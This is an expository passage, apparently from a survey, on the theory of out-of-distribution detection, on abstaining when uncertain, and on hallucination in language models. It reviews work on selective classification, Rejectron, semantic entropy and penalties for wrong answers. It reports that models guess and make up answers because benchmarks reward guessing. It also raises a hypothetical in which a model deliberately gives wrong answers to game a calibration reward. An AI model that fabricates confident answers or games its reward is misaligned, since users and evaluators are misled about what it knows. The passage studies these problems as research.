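In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) looked for assumptions that make detection possible and judged each by two standards. Under uniform learnability, one can state in advance how many samples are enough for a given accuracy. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner decides when to stop sampling, and the number of samples it needs may depend on the unknown distribution.

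A lack of overlap does not guarantee success by either standard. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except for a gap of unknown position and width, and all outsiders fall in that gap. A sample of 1,000 familiar inputs would almost certainly not reveal a gap one millionth wide. A learner that accepts the whole range would accept every outsider, while one that accepts only the exact values it has sampled would reject nearly all familiar inputs. Enough extra samples would reveal this gap, but not narrower ones. There is also no way to determine from the samples when to stop sampling, because a range with no gap produces samples that look the same as those from a range whose gap is too narrow to detect.

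This result also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is uniformly learnable whenever the class of rules contains a perfect one and is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. The usual measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample is the class of rules that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule in it rejects two numbers. A single labelled outsider would identify the right rule, but samples of familiar inputs do not.

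The table summarises their results. "No" means that the assumption does not always suffice. For convex regions, the "No" applies in two or more dimensions.

| Assumption | Learnable if the learner decides when to stop? | Learnable with a number of samples fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between familiar inputs and outsiders | Yes | Only if the size of the familiar region is limited |
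| No overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Only if the size of the familiar region is limited |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No | No |
| No overlap, a convex familiar region, and familiar inputs that have a density | Yes | No |

The positive results come from variants of one procedure. Given the samples S, it considers every pair (D_in, D_out) that the assumptions allow and in which D_in could have produced S. It accepts x only if no outsider distribution D_out in these pairs could produce x. If the assumptions are true, the real pair is among those considered, so the procedure never accepts an outsider. It can err only by rejecting familiar inputs, and with suitable assumptions these errors become rare as samples accumulate.

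If the minimum distance is τ, for example, every input within τ of a sample is safe. If τ is 1 and the samples are 2 and 5, the procedure accepts everything from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 6. It rejects 3.5, which may be familiar, until a closer sample arrives. This is the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 and a threshold of τ, but the proof assumes that τ is known beforehand.

In many dimensions it may also need an impossible number of samples. Suppose familiar inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, τ is 0.1, and distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. Each sample then makes a small cube with sides of 0.2 safe, so covering the whole cube takes at least 5^d samples in d dimensions. That is 5 samples in one dimension, about 9.8 million in ten and about 10^2147 in 3,072. Real photographs presumably occupy a much smaller region than the whole cube. A designer could measure distances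 between features instead, but training a network does not guarantee any distance between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as the overlap between dogs and cats showed.

An assumption of smoothness can replace the assumption of a minimum distance. A density f is Hölder continuous if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · |x − y|^γ for fixed constants C and γ, so it cannot rise abruptly. If the outsiders' density is smooth and is zero wherever familiar inputs occur, small enough balls around the samples contain few outsiders. If the density of familiar inputs is smooth, places where it is high must be some distance from all outsiders. The learner can then estimate the density and accept inputs where it is high, which is Bishop's rule. The theorem gives conditions under which that rule works, although C and γ depend on the choice of coordinates, as densities do.

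A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the whole shape formed by joining the samples is safe. That shape can still leave out nearly all familiar inputs. Suppose 99% of them lie exactly on the edge of a circle and 1% inside it. With any finite number of samples, the shape touches the edge only at its corners, so it covers at most 1% of the distribution. Requiring the familiar inputs to have a probability density rules out this concentration on the edge.

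Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data have some of these favourable properties. That is plausible, but their theorems do not test it.

### Answering when every consistent rule agrees

Other guarantees concern whether the answer is correct rather than where the input came from. They assume that the true rule belongs to a known class of rules, called hypotheses. The analyser discards every hypothesis that conflicts with a labelled example and answers a new input only if all the remaining hypotheses agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed this approach for classifiers in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010).

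Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, and the correct label is "yes" from some threshold upwards and "no" below it. If 3 is labelled "no" and 7 is labelled "yes", the threshold must be 4, 5, 6 or 7. All four possible thresholds give "no" up to 3 and "yes" from 7, so the analyser can answer there. They give different labels at 4, 5 and 6, so the analyser replies "don't know" for those numbers.

If someone supplies the right label after each such reply, the analyser needs at most three labels. Whenever the hypotheses disagree, the label eliminates at least one, and after three eliminations only one is left. If the analyser receives 5 first, one label leaves two hypotheses, which disagree on only one number.

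The answers are guaranteed to be correct only if the true rule is a threshold. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only from 6 to 8. Both original labels are consistent with this rule, so all four hypotheses still agree on "yes" at 9, and the analyser gives that wrong answer. Requesting more labels doesn't expose the mistake, because the analyser requests them only for 4, 5 and 6, and those labels ("no", "no" and "yes") fit a threshold of 6.

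A designer who suspected this could add all intervals to the class. The analyser would then reply "don't know" to every number above 7, including 9. If the numbers 8, 9, 10 and so on arrive in order and all turn out to be "yes", each label still leaves the next number undecided, so the analyser may never stop replying "don't know". If the class contained every possible labelling, the analyser could not answer any input that lacked a label. Enlarging the class makes it more likely to contain the true labelling but leaves more inputs that the analyser cannot answer.

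Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) generalised this way of learning into a framework called *Knows What It Knows*. The learner must either answer accurately or reply "don't know" and receive feedback, and the number of "don't know" replies must stay within a polynomial bound. For N hypotheses without noise, the argument above gives a bound of N − 1, so with a million hypotheses the learner may reply "don't know" up to 999,999 times.

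Allowing a few mistakes can reduce the number of "don't know" replies. If 99 hypotheses predict "yes" and one predicts "no", the analyser can answer "yes". It is wrong only if the hypothesis predicting "no" is the true rule, and that mistake eliminates the other 99. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Sayedi and others on this trade-off.

The forum post *Open-Category Classification*, which discusses classifiers that can reply "I don't know", criticises the framework for assuming that inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues instead describe the inputs as an arbitrary sequence, and the threshold argument does work for inputs in any order. The post also objects that nobody knew an efficient algorithm for classes as complex as neural networks, which is the more serious obstacle.

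### A system that checks infinitely many hypotheses

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies unanimity to a program that translates questions into database queries. Each hypothesis maps every word to a collection of query terms, and a question's translation is the sum of its words' terms. The training examples pair whole questions with their translations but don't show which word produced which term.

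Suppose the examples are "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". The system can then translate "area of Ohio", because it equals

"cities in Ohio" − "cities in Iowa" + "area of Iowa",

and every consistent hypothesis must give the same result for this combination: the terms for "area" and "Ohio". The examples do not determine whether the word "area" or the word "of" produces the term for area. The system therefore has to reply "don't know" to a question that contains "area" without "of".

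The number of consistent hypotheses may be infinite, but the system needs to compare only two. It picks one from the interior of the set of consistent hypotheses and another at random from a small ball around it. Because translations depend linearly on the hypothesis, the hypotheses that agree with the first on a disputed question form a slice with zero volume, which a random choice misses with probability 1. If the two agree, all consistent hypotheses therefore agree. This proof does not cover neural-network ensembles, so agreement among their members is only an approximate check of unanimity.

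Khani and colleagues trained the system on 600 questions about US geography from the GeoQuery collection and tested it on 280 others. It gave complete translations for 59% of the test questions and made no errors. The best existing system was right on 91.1% but offered no guarantee. The theorem does not explain the perfect record, because real questions violated its assumptions and the researchers had to remove training examples that did not fit. With only about 165 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.8%, at 95% confidence.

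### Using unlabelled test inputs

Requiring complete unanimity is often too strict. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a learner can relax this requirement if it has access to the unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer. This access is possible when inputs arrive in batches, such as a day's scans, or when a system reviews its decisions afterwards.

An example shows why seeing the test inputs helps. Suppose the right answer is "yes" on some unknown interval and "no" elsewhere, and all 1,000 training numbers have the label "no". The interval must lie in a gap between neighbouring training numbers or beyond the outermost ones. If the learner answers "no" in every gap, it might get every future input wrong, because they could all fall in the interval. If it declines to answer in every gap, it rejects nearly all new numbers, even those from the same source as the training numbers.

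With 1,000 unlabelled test inputs, the learner can reject only the gaps that contain more than 31 of them and answer "no" elsewhere. The interval lies in one gap, so the learner makes at most 31 errors, or 3.1%. At most 31 gaps can contain that many test inputs. Each gap typically holds one or two thousandths of the familiar distribution, so rejecting 31 gaps means rejecting roughly 3% to 6% of familiar inputs.

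In the general setting, which the researchers call PQ learning, labelled examples come from a distribution P and unlabelled test inputs from any other distribution Q. The true rule belongs to a known class and stays the same. The learner must keep two rates low: the share of inputs from Q that it answers wrongly, and the share of inputs from P that it rejects. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

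1. Choose a rule h from the class that labels all the training examples correctly.
2. Look for another rule c in the class that agrees with h on every training input but differs from it on enough of the inputs not yet rejected to make up more than a fraction ε of the whole test set.
3. If there is such a rule, reject every input on which c and h differ, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

When the algorithm stops, h answers at most a fraction ε of the whole test set wrongly. If it got more wrong, the true rule would qualify as c, because it also agrees with h on every training input. The error rate among the answered inputs can be much higher. For example, if ε = 5% and the algorithm rejects 90% of the test inputs, up to half of the answers could be wrong. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training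 input, and with enough of them it will rarely reject new inputs from P.

For n training examples, n test inputs and a class of VC dimension d, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. At most a share ε* of inputs from P are rejections and at most 2ε* of new inputs from Q are wrong answers, where

ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n.

With d = 2, as for intervals, and δ = 0.01, the upper bounds for a sample of 10,000 are 13% rejections and 26% errors. With a million examples, they fall to 1.5% and 3.1%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can improve on the √(d/n) rate, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning without a shift.

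The guarantee limits the rejection rate on P but not directly on Q. The rate on Q can exceed the rate on P by up to the total variation distance between P and Q, so the learner may reject every scan from a new scanner if those scans are nothing like the old ones. Goldwasser and colleagues also advise against using the method when the training data under-represent some groups of people, because its rejections could be unevenly distributed across those groups too.

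The method handles covariate shift but not semantic shift, because it assumes the true rule assigns one of the known labels. It is also sensitive to small departures from the assumption that the true rule is in the class. If the best rule in the class errs on a share η of inputs from both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of √η (√η is 10% when η is 1%).

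*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) combines this setting with Chow's fixed loss c for each abstention. The algorithm's loss is guaranteed to be at most the usual bound plus c times the total variation distance between the training and test input distributions. If c is 0.2 and the distance is 0.3, the shift adds 0.06 to the bound.

### Rejecting single inputs or whole test sets

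Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the rule in the class with the fewest errors, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes. In search of faster methods, theorists introduced testable learning with distribution shift, an apparently easier task in which the learner may reject the whole test set. The learner must accept the test set if it follows the training distribution, and must have low error whenever it accepts. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) shows that any algorithm for PQ learning can also be used for this task.

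Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove the converse. If the whole-set learner accepts, its answers are already good enough. If it rejects, it has in effect detected a difference between training and test inputs. The researchers amplify this difference by repeatedly dividing the input space until each region is one of three kinds. They use the learner's answers in regions where it accepts, and reject inputs in regions where nearly all the inputs are test inputs. In the third kind, nearly all the inputs are training inputs, so errors hardly matter because few test inputs fall there.

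Given the equivalence, whole-set rejection, the coarser task, is no easier when the training distribution can be anything. An efficient algorithm for learning halfspaces (rules that divide the inputs by a flat boundary) in either setting would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Fast algorithms for whole-set rejection exist, but they assume a well-behaved training distribution, such as a Gaussian.

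A learner avoids this difficulty if it can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. In the simplest case, the correct label is the sign of w · x, where w and x have length 1. The learner uses the requested labels to find a vector v within γ/3 of w, so v · x differs from w · x by at most γ/3 for any x. If the learner answers only when |v · x| is at least 2γ/3, the sign is correct whatever distribution x came from. Klivans and colleagues extend this to inputs near the boundary by transforming the data and repeating the procedure.

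### Detecting false statements from true ones

A similar limit applies to language models. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector can learn to tell if a model hallucinates, that is, produces false statements. The set of true statements, K, is unknown but belongs to a known list of possible sets. The detector receives the members of K one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if its verdict about the model is always right from some point on.

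Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could identify K itself from the same examples, which is impossible for most lists of sets. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The model produces all of them. An adversary shows the detector statement 1 repeatedly until it reports that the model hallucinates. The detector must eventually report this, because statement 1 may be the only true one. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats both until the detector reports hallucination again, and so on. If this continues forever, every statement is shown as true, so the model never hallucinates, yet the detector reports infinitely often that it does.

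Labelled errors remove the obstacle for every list of sets. If the detector eventually receives every possible statement, each labelled true or false, it can check whether the model produces any of the false ones. It declares that the model hallucinates once it finds one, and until then declares that the model does not.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. The support is limited, because the positive theorem requires labels for every possible statement in the long run and puts no limit on how long detection may take. A favourable verdict means only that the detector has not found an error yet. The verdict also applies to the model as a whole, so it does not show which answers to trust.

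### Agents that ask for help

An agent can apply unanimity to its actions by keeping a set of plausible models of its environment and asking a mentor, such as a person, when the models disagree about what is safe. If there are N deterministic models and the mentor's reply always settles the disagreement, the agent asks at most N − 1 times, as in the threshold example.

When events are random, a single observation rarely rules out a model. The agent can instead give each model a probability, update it by Bayes' rule, and drop models whose probability falls below some level a. If the true model starts with probability w, the chance that the agent ever drops it is at most a/w. With 1,000 equally likely models and a = 1/100,000, this chance is at most 1%. If the true model is not in the set, w is 0 and the bound is meaningless.

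Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that judges each plan by the worst result any of its plausible models predicts, and that can hand control to a mentor at any step. Assuming that the truth is among the agent's models, Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it also probably avoids causing kinds of event that have never happened before.

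Plaut, Zhu and Russell, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), study agents whose mistakes may be irreparable. They show that in general an agent must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a sufficiently simple class and what the agent learns about one situation carries over to similar ones, the agent can bring both the share of steps on which it asks and its shortfall compared with the mentor towards zero. This guarantee depends on the assumption about the class, just as the guarantee for thresholds depends on the assumption that the truth is a threshold.

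Agents in practice rarely keep such a set of models. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and colleagues studied agents trained on a video game in which the coin was always next to the right-hand wall, so the training could not show whether the goal was the coin or the wall. When the coin was elsewhere, sophisticated out-of-distribution detectors were ineffective at deciding when to ask for help, and simply asking after a long time without success worked better. An agent that had kept both "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" as possible goals would have had a reason to ask as soon as they required different actions.

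### Does certification require an exact rule?

Rocha and colleagues claim that only a system that commits to a hypothesis from an exact class can certify which answers its training data leave undetermined. They call a class exact if its rules can have the same structure as the process that generated the data. As evidence, they report that for the function sin(x² + y²), an ensemble of networks disagreed most about the distant inputs whose values could be worked out.

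A program that searched through formulas found the function from the training data alone. Its error on those data was about 10⁻³², some thirty orders of magnitude smaller than that of the next distinct formula. This gap served as the certificate that the program had found the true rule. Its predictions were accurate to about 10⁻¹⁶ on the 56.3% of distant inputs whose values repeat part of the training range. A neural network that fits its training data well provides no comparable sign of whether it has learned the rule or only a good approximation.

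The 56.3% figure depends on knowing that the function repeats. That knowledge comes from the formula, because the data cover only 0.61 of one period and could not have shown it. But anyone who trusts the formula can also compute the other 43.7%, which Rocha and colleagues describe as undetermined. The 56.3% is therefore the share that someone could certify if they knew the period from another source but did not know the formula.

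The choice of function class matters at least as much as the search. A function that equals sin(x² + y²) throughout the training region and is constant beyond it fits the data equally well, but the program never tests it because its building blocks do not produce such functions. The same thing happened when the analyser limited to thresholds was unanimous and wrong at 9.

Rocha and colleagues tested what happens when the class of formulas is wrong by removing the sine from the building blocks. The program returned a wrong formula, which still scored 64 units better than the other candidates, when a lead of 27 would have been enough to select it. Anyone who only compared the candidates with each other would therefore have accepted a wrong answer. The mistake was detectable because the formula's error, 0.022, was four orders of magnitude above the noise in the data. If the noise had been as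 large as that error, a user could easily have accepted the formula.

The researchers answer the objection about choosing the class by arguing that neural networks also rely on prior assumptions, spread over their architecture and training, while a list of building blocks can be inspected. This makes the assumptions easier to check, but it does not make them true. When discussing how many examples such methods need, the researchers themselves call having the right rule in the class "precisely the difficult part".

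An analyser can guarantee some of its answers without identifying the true rule. With the labels at 3 and 7, the threshold analyser certifies its answers at 2 and 9 and identifies 4, 5 and 6 as open, although it still has four hypotheses. Khani's system translates "area of Ohio" without settling what "of" means, and Rejectron limits its errors without finding the true rule. All three still need a hypothesis class that contains the true rule.

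## Language models that say they do not know

The guarantees in the previous section assume a known class of rules or a known region of familiar inputs, and a large language model has neither. Its training text includes much of the public internet, and few people outside the company that built it can inspect that text. Almost any question also resembles something in the training text. A request for an obscure scientist's birthday looks just like a request for Einstein's, so a density estimate or a feature distance would probably accept both, although the model may be able to give only one of the dates correctly.

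### What replaces "in-distribution"

For a model that answers questions, competence depends on whether it has learned the fact, whether the question has a definite answer and whether the model can do the reasoning.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. The model lacked this fact but gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. This was a failure of reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

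A question can also lack a definite answer. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates data uncertainty, where the question is ambiguous or leaves out information, from model uncertainty, where the question has one answer but the model cannot reach it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) cites an earlier finding that over half of the questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, are ambiguous, meaning that they have several plausible answers.

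Unusual wording can still cause errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training text and may mislead some models. Resemblance to the training data is therefore still one of several factors that affect whether a model makes an error.

The training data give an estimate of how many facts a model lacks. Alan Turing showed that the share of samples seen exactly once estimates the probability that the next sample will be new. Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. They prove that a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text, almost always has an error rate on such facts of at least

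s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here, s is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If N is 100 million and s is 20%, the error rate is at least 18.0% minus δ.

This bound does not apply to every system. A table of stored answers combined with a calculator could answer the questions it covers and reply "I don't know" to the rest. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining only works if the model's uncertainty is high when its answer would be wrong.

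### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The simplest signal is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. This is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a four-token answer has a probability of 0.66 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. Detectors therefore often average over the tokens, as perplexity does, which gives both answers the same score.

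Later training can distort these probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning but not after. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, looked for a similar change in four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Developers typically train such models first to imitate example replies and then to produce replies that graders prefer. From the first stage to the second, the average probability of the chosen option, minus the accuracy, rose by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. Rescaling each model's probabilities by a single fitted number removed nearly all of the calibration difference, and the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well at both stages. The second stage had mostly inflated the models'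 confidence, which a higher threshold can correct.

Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt that gives a model its earlier answer and has it choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). In a related method, P(True), the score is the probability that the model replies "true" when asked whether its answer is true.

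Stated confidence was a poor predictor of whether Moon's models would answer. They gave nearly the same high confidence to most answers. When Moon told them to answer only if their confidence was above a given level, they answered questions where their stated confidence was above that level only 6.2 percentage points more often than questions where it was below. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

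### Semantic entropy

Token probabilities have a further problem, which is that they depend on wording. A model that is certain about the capital of France may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead:

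1. Sample several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Another language model judges this.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups from each group's probability, p_g.

The full version computes p_g from the token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group. It works about as well and does not require access to the probabilities.

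One of their examples is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", about a cancer drug. The right answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers KRAS G12D. Suppose it gives ten answers, each in different words:

| Meaning | Answers | Share | −share × log₂ share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| EGFR, another protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |

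The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 1.295 bits. If all ten answers meant KRAS G12C, it would be 0. Entropy computed over the exact wordings would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, in both cases, so it could not distinguish uncertainty about the fact from variation in phrasing.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for P(True). The method needs no labelled examples, so it has no calibration set that a new topic could make outdated.

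The researchers also tested longer texts, using biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. A language model split each biography into factual claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers scored each claim by averaging the semantic entropy over its questions. On 150 claims, this score detected false ones better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

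The grouping step can go wrong. In one case, some sampled answers gave the launch of a television service as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer. The method also does not distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. If a question has two valid readings and a model's samples split evenly between the correct answers to each, the semantic entropy is 1 bit, the same as if the model were guessing between two answers.

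### Mistakes that a model repeats

If all ten answers are KRAS G12D and that is wrong, the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They state that their method does not cover errors like this one, which a model may have learned from a common misconception in its training data.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this matters. It calls an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's main answer. It compares how well several signals separate right answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two question sets.

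| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition of a self-consistent error. An error counts as self-consistent only if the samples agree, and agreement gives low entropy, so correct answers can hardly score lower. The decline in the other two signals is more informative because the definition does not require it. P(True) kept some ability to detect these errors, while token probability was often close to chance.

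Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The errors that remain as models improve may therefore be the ones that sampling cannot detect. Different models seldom made the same self-consistent errors, so checking one model against another may help detect them.

### Why grading rewards guessing

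Language models rarely express their uncertainty, even though they may have some information about it. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to how developers test them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Chow's rule implies that guessing on such a test is never worse than abstaining.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One responds "I do not know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, with a 25% chance of being right each time, and scores 70 on average, with 30 wrong answers. A developer who compares the models only by score would therefore choose the one that makes up answers.

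Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but judging by its instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a false statement. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination will not help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

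Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

p − λ(1 − p),

which is positive when p > λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, one sets λ/(1 + λ) = t, which gives

λ = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, for t = 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) With t = 0.75, a model with 80% confidence in its answer gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with 70% confidence loses 0.2. In the example above, the model that abstains still scores 60, and the one that guesses scores 70 − 90 = −20. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 − t for abstaining.

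Several national exams have already used penalties of this kind. The newer part of the proposal is to state the threshold in the question, and to do so in the benchmarks that developers already use. A single model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model does best depends on the penalty.

### Objections to the incentive argument

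The proof shows what a perfect test-taker would do under right-or-wrong grading, and the survey shows that such grading is common, but neither shows how much it contributes to guessing in current models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument but lists other sources of overconfidence, such as fine-tuning that sharpens a model's probabilities and human feedback that rewards confident replies whether or not they are right. Moon's finding that confidence rose when developers trained on preferences is consistent with these other sources, although those preferences may themselves favour confident guesses.

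Penalties also do not give a model information that it lacks. Suppose a model is 95% confident in KRAS G12D, but that answer is wrong. Even at t = 0.9, the model would answer and lose 9 points, because its confidence would give it no reason to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious. It also leaves out ambiguity that depends on the user. If someone asks about "phones" and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones is wrong, but nothing in the question shows that.

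### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The journal version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes a test of four leading models. As Moon summarises it, the models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. However, at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that never answered.

Moon's own tests of smaller models were less encouraging. He tested 12 versions of open models, from three stages of training in each of four families, and stated the scoring rule with each question. In some runs he added a line telling the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often models abstained, in per cent, on the same 500 factual questions.

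| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | Rule and reply line, t = 0.5 | Rule and reply line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |

The extra line greatly increased abstention, but the threshold had almost no effect. A benchmark that included this line and reported only the abstention rate would make the models look cautious, although they were responding to the wording rather than the stakes. With the rule alone, all 12 models scored below zero at t = 0.75, where abstaining on everything would have scored zero.

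A model could abstain at a constant rate and still follow the rule if its confidence were below 0.5 on almost every question. This may explain some of the results with the reply line, but it cannot explain why a model would decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. With the rule alone, such reversals affected 13.5% of the questions on average and 40.1% for one model, although some may be due to random variation or to the wording changing the model's confidence.

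Moon tested whether the models could follow the rule when they did not have to estimate their own chance of being right. He showed each model its own answer, told it that the answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, and asked whether to give it. At 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and withholds it when t is 0.9. On a scale where full compliance is 1 and ignoring the threshold is 0, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but as the table shows, it still did not adjust its abstention on ordinary questions.

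Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon used questions with known answers to convert P(True) into a probability of being right, and gave the model's answer only if that probability exceeded t. As expected, the system answered fewer questions but was more accurate as t rose. It answered 46% of questions with 71% accuracy at t = 0.5, 17% with 82% accuracy at 0.75, and 4% with 89% accuracy at 0.9.

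That conversion used questions from the same collections as the test. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than it would have by answering none. A score calibrated on one kind of question can be overconfident on another, as with the conformal sets described earlier.

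Kalai and colleagues propose that developers should optimise models for the new scoring. In these tests, models trained under other incentives were only told the scoring rule, so the results show only whether those models already follow it and do not refute the incentive argument.

### Training for calibrated confidence and abstention

Reinforcement learning for reasoning typically gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it has the same flaw as the benchmarks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give a confidence q with its answer and add a term that rewards calibration. With squared error as the measure of calibration, such a reward is

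R = y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². For p = 0.7, the honest confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49, while claiming certainty earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40.

Damani and colleagues raise the worry that a model might deliberately give answers certain to be wrong, so that it could state a confidence of 0 and be perfectly calibrated. With the reward above, this strategy earns 0. Since p² increases with p, the model always does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly.

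Training a model to respond to any threshold in the prompt has proved harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, who varied the threshold at random during training and used the t/(1 − t) penalty. The model did not learn to adjust its decisions to the threshold, and they attributed this to noisy training across so many targets. Moon cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which a single model given varying penalties also responded weakly. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better and beat an external threshold when the penalty was high.

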